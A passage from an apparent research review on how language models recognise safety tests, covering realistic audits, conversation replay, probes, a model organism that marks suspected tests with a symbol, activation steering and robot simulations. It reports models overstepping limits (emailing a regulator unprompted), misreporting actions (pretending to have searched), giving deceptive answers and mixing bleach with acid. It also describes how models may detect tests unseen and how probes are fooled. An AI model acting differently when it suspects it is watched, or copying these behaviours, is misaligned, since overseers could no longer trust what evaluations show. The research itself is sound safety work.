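All four remained well below 50%. The same model helped choose the actions and scored the finished transcript, so the win rate is not a fully held-out check. But separate judge models found fewer statements about being tested, which is some independent support.

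The method also made audits stray from what they were meant to test. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence to the original scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Using Opus 4.8 for the critiques restored adherence, so the critiques caused the drop. Realism still improved in scenarios where adherence stayed about the same, so the drop in adherence doesn't fully explain the gains.

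More realistic audits also exposed different behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harm that was part of routine work. In the ordinary audits, the harm had been stated openly and the model had refused. GPT-5.5 behaved badly less often. In the ordinary audits, it had sometimes taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found clear wrongdoing and could not reach a responsible person. The realistic audits rarely created that situation.

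The researchers also spent a similar amount of computation on longer audits, with up to 235 auditor turns instead of 30. The worst behaviour in these audits was more severe than any in the realistic ones, but they looked less real. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique and revision on the same scenarios. Longer audits are therefore better for finding as many failures as possible, while realistic ones are more useful if the model might be hiding its behaviour.

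Their second technique, DISH, runs the target inside real coding software instead of an imitation. On coding scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%. But when they recreated 50 real coding tasks, the best single method stayed below 20% for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. This is a much larger environmental gap than Souly and colleagues found with older models. The two studies used different models, simulations and comparison questions, so better detection by newer models is only one possible reason.

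### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues get natural prompts by using messages from real people rather than inventing a user. They take a real conversation with an earlier model, keep everything up to and including a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply.

GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones. On three measures of evaluation awareness, replayed conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. But GPT-5.2 said it was being tested for alignment in 1.2–26.8% of traditional alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

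This realism also made the results more predictive. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, replay correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better overall than assuming nothing had changed. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2, probably mainly because the replay software didn't match the real service.

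Replay is harder when the model uses tools, because a new model may take actions that the old one didn't. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools. A GPT-5.4 judge, shown a real continuation and a simulated one, mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator also had the original session, the matching code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. But the researchers had refined the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against the same judge, while also improving the judge, so a different judge might find differences that this one missed.

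For a red team, the main weakness of replaying real conversations is that it only covers situations that have already occurred. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a hybrid method called LURE, which replays a real session and adds a test request at the end. This resembles Christiano's suggestion of editing a recorded observation, but the added request may reveal that the session is a test.

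### From format to context

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether prompts were tests and had them explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, over 90% of the explanations cited format or artificial-looking details, such as multiple-choice options or made-up names. In models with about 12 billion, the share was around 60%. About 35% of the larger models' explanations referred to a remembered benchmark or to the purpose of the request.

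A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so they also used integrated gradients, which estimate how much each token contributes to a decision. The method starts from a blank input b and moves in small steps to the real input x. For input value i, the contribution to the score F is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path

where F is the model's score for "Evaluation" minus its score for "Deployment". In the smaller of two related models, the most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal. In the larger one they accounted for about 45%. Removing a few telltale words should therefore work less well as models grow. Larger models haven't stopped using format, though, as GPT-5.2's reliance on exam-style questions shows.

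A prompt's format can also mislead the tester. Many studies train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations, to separate tests from real use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained one on a small Llama model's activations for benchmark questions and ordinary chats. The probe flagged 94.5% of real users' requests as tests after another model rewrote them in benchmark format, and it missed every casually worded test item.

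Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. This probe wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the reformatted requests and caught all the casual test items. Because its training and test examples came from the same four collections, it may partly have learned to recognise the collections. The first result is still a warning for anyone who uses such a probe as a loss, because the optimiser could lower the score by removing multiple-choice options and leave every other sign of a test in place.

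### Looking for awareness that models do not mention

Heidari and colleagues compared what six open models represent internally with what they say. They used 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations between the two to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it.

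In each model's best layer, this score separated tests from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the score hardly predicted which replies did. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, about what random directions gave. Either the models noticed tests without saying so, or the score measured something else, such as format.

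To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. For this purpose, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism (a model trained to have a property researchers want to study). They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests in its reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers.

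The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to one set of multiple-choice questions, but in 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests. When the researchers wrote in the system prompt that the session was a test, the rate for harmful requests rose to 94.3%. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. Across four datasets, the best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.66. Two newer methods for translating activations into words reached 0.72 and 0.63. On one of the datasets, none of the three methods was clearly better than chance.

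This is discouraging for feature matching, because a tester can't safely minimise a signal that nobody can measure well. However, the symbol is an imperfect label, since it rarely appeared in tasks with tools, even in sessions that the system prompt identified as tests. The result also comes from a single model.

### Steering activations towards deployment

Testers can also leave the prompt alone and change the model's internal state, a simple relative of relaxed adversarial training. Activation steering adds a direction v to the activations h while the model reads or writes:

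h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength. If v points from "test" to "real use", the model should behave more as it would in real use.

Donnelly and colleagues compared this with telling the model organism that it was not being tested. The table gives the share of answers that contained the symbol.

| Prompts | No intervention | Steering towards deployment | Told "not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
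| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Real chats (WildChat) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Steering worked well where awareness was already low and badly where the format strongly suggested a test. The plain statement worked everywhere, but a model that has learned to expect deceptive tests might not believe it. Saying that the session was a "deployment" hardly helped with the multiple-choice questions, where the symbol still appeared 98.3% of the time, perhaps because a question can be part of a deployment and still be a test.

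In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, steering towards "evaluation" made models mention tests more often, but steering towards "deployment" did not consistently lower the rate of mentions, which was already near zero. Very strong steering sometimes produced empty or broken replies.

There is better evidence that steering can change behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues describe an earlier model organism that added type labels to its code only when it classified its situation as a test. Steering towards deployment made it do this less often. But the researchers had trained the habit in and knew what to look for. As in latent adversarial training, the steered state may also be one that no real input produces.

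### Rendered scenes for models that control robots

Many language models now accept images, so the original question about rendered scenes has come back. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six of these models on eleven robot tasks in which an ordinary instruction hides a hazard. In one task, the robot is told to empty leftovers into a waste beaker, but the beaker holds acid and one of the leftovers is bleach. The settings range from answering a question in chat to controlling a simulated robot arm through rendered camera frames.

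The frames are not photorealistic, but models rarely remarked that the scene was simulated. Where Alt could read their reasoning, the models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop episodes, in which a model acts, observes the result and acts again. The closed-loop figure covers both the camera version and a text-only one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the suspicion. Claude Fable 5.2 provided only summaries of its reasoning, and the GPT models rarely provided any.

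A model can evidently see poor rendering without saying that it suspects a test, but Alt did not compare activations on these frames with activations on photographs. The story may have mattered more than the graphics. In early versions, models often suspected a test when they met the hazard immediately, so Alt added one or two harmless tasks before it.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, tests in simulators make such models look safer than they are. But obvious hazards could also have made the model both more suspicious and more cautious. In one episode, the model suspected a test, guessed that it was expected to mix bleach with hydrochloric acid, and did so.

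A test can also mislead without arousing suspicion. A chat question may look natural and still be a poor guide to how the same model will control a robot. Across the six models, the rate of unsafe actions was 14% in chat and 47% in the robot simulator, and the increase occurred only in the three open-weight models.

### Optimising prompts against an internal signal

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full language-model version of feature matching, in which gradients guide changes to a test prompt until its activations match those from real use. Researchers have tried several parts of it.

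The attempt closest to the image method is *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025). It used a probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which had found that models internally represent existing deception tests as artificial. Another model wrote seven versions of each of 371 role-play prompts, and the researchers kept the version that the probe scored as most like real use. This raised the share of prompts above the probe's threshold for real use from 14.8% to 26.4%, while random changes raised it only to 15.1%.

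Llama gave deceptive answers to 350 of the original prompts and 204 of the rewritten ones. Claude Opus 4.1's count fell from 205 to 97. But the rewriting also changed the task, so the drop doesn't necessarily show that models are more honest in real use, which would be the opposite of what a red team fears. One original prompt cast the model as an employee who had missed a deadline and wanted to avoid blame, and whose manager asked what went wrong. In the new version, a user described the same problem and asked for advice. A model could lie in character in the first case and advise honesty in the second even if the added realism had no effect on it.

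Singh and Chaudhary used gradients more directly. They collected the words that integrated gradients linked to "Evaluation" or "Deployment", and a language model used this list to edit 200 prompts that the tested models had confidently labelled as tests. On average, editing alone changed the label to real use for 48.2% of the prompts, steering alone for 27.0%, and both together for 70.5%. They did not measure whether the models then behaved as they would in real use.

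Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried choosing each auditor action by the probability that a copy of the target assigned to the answer "deployment". With eleven rounds of revision, the realism win rate rose from 12% to 35% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3% to 11% for Opus 4.7. This version uses only the model's output, so it doesn't need access to activations. However, it can improve only what shows up in the model's answers, and a deceptive model could give false ones.
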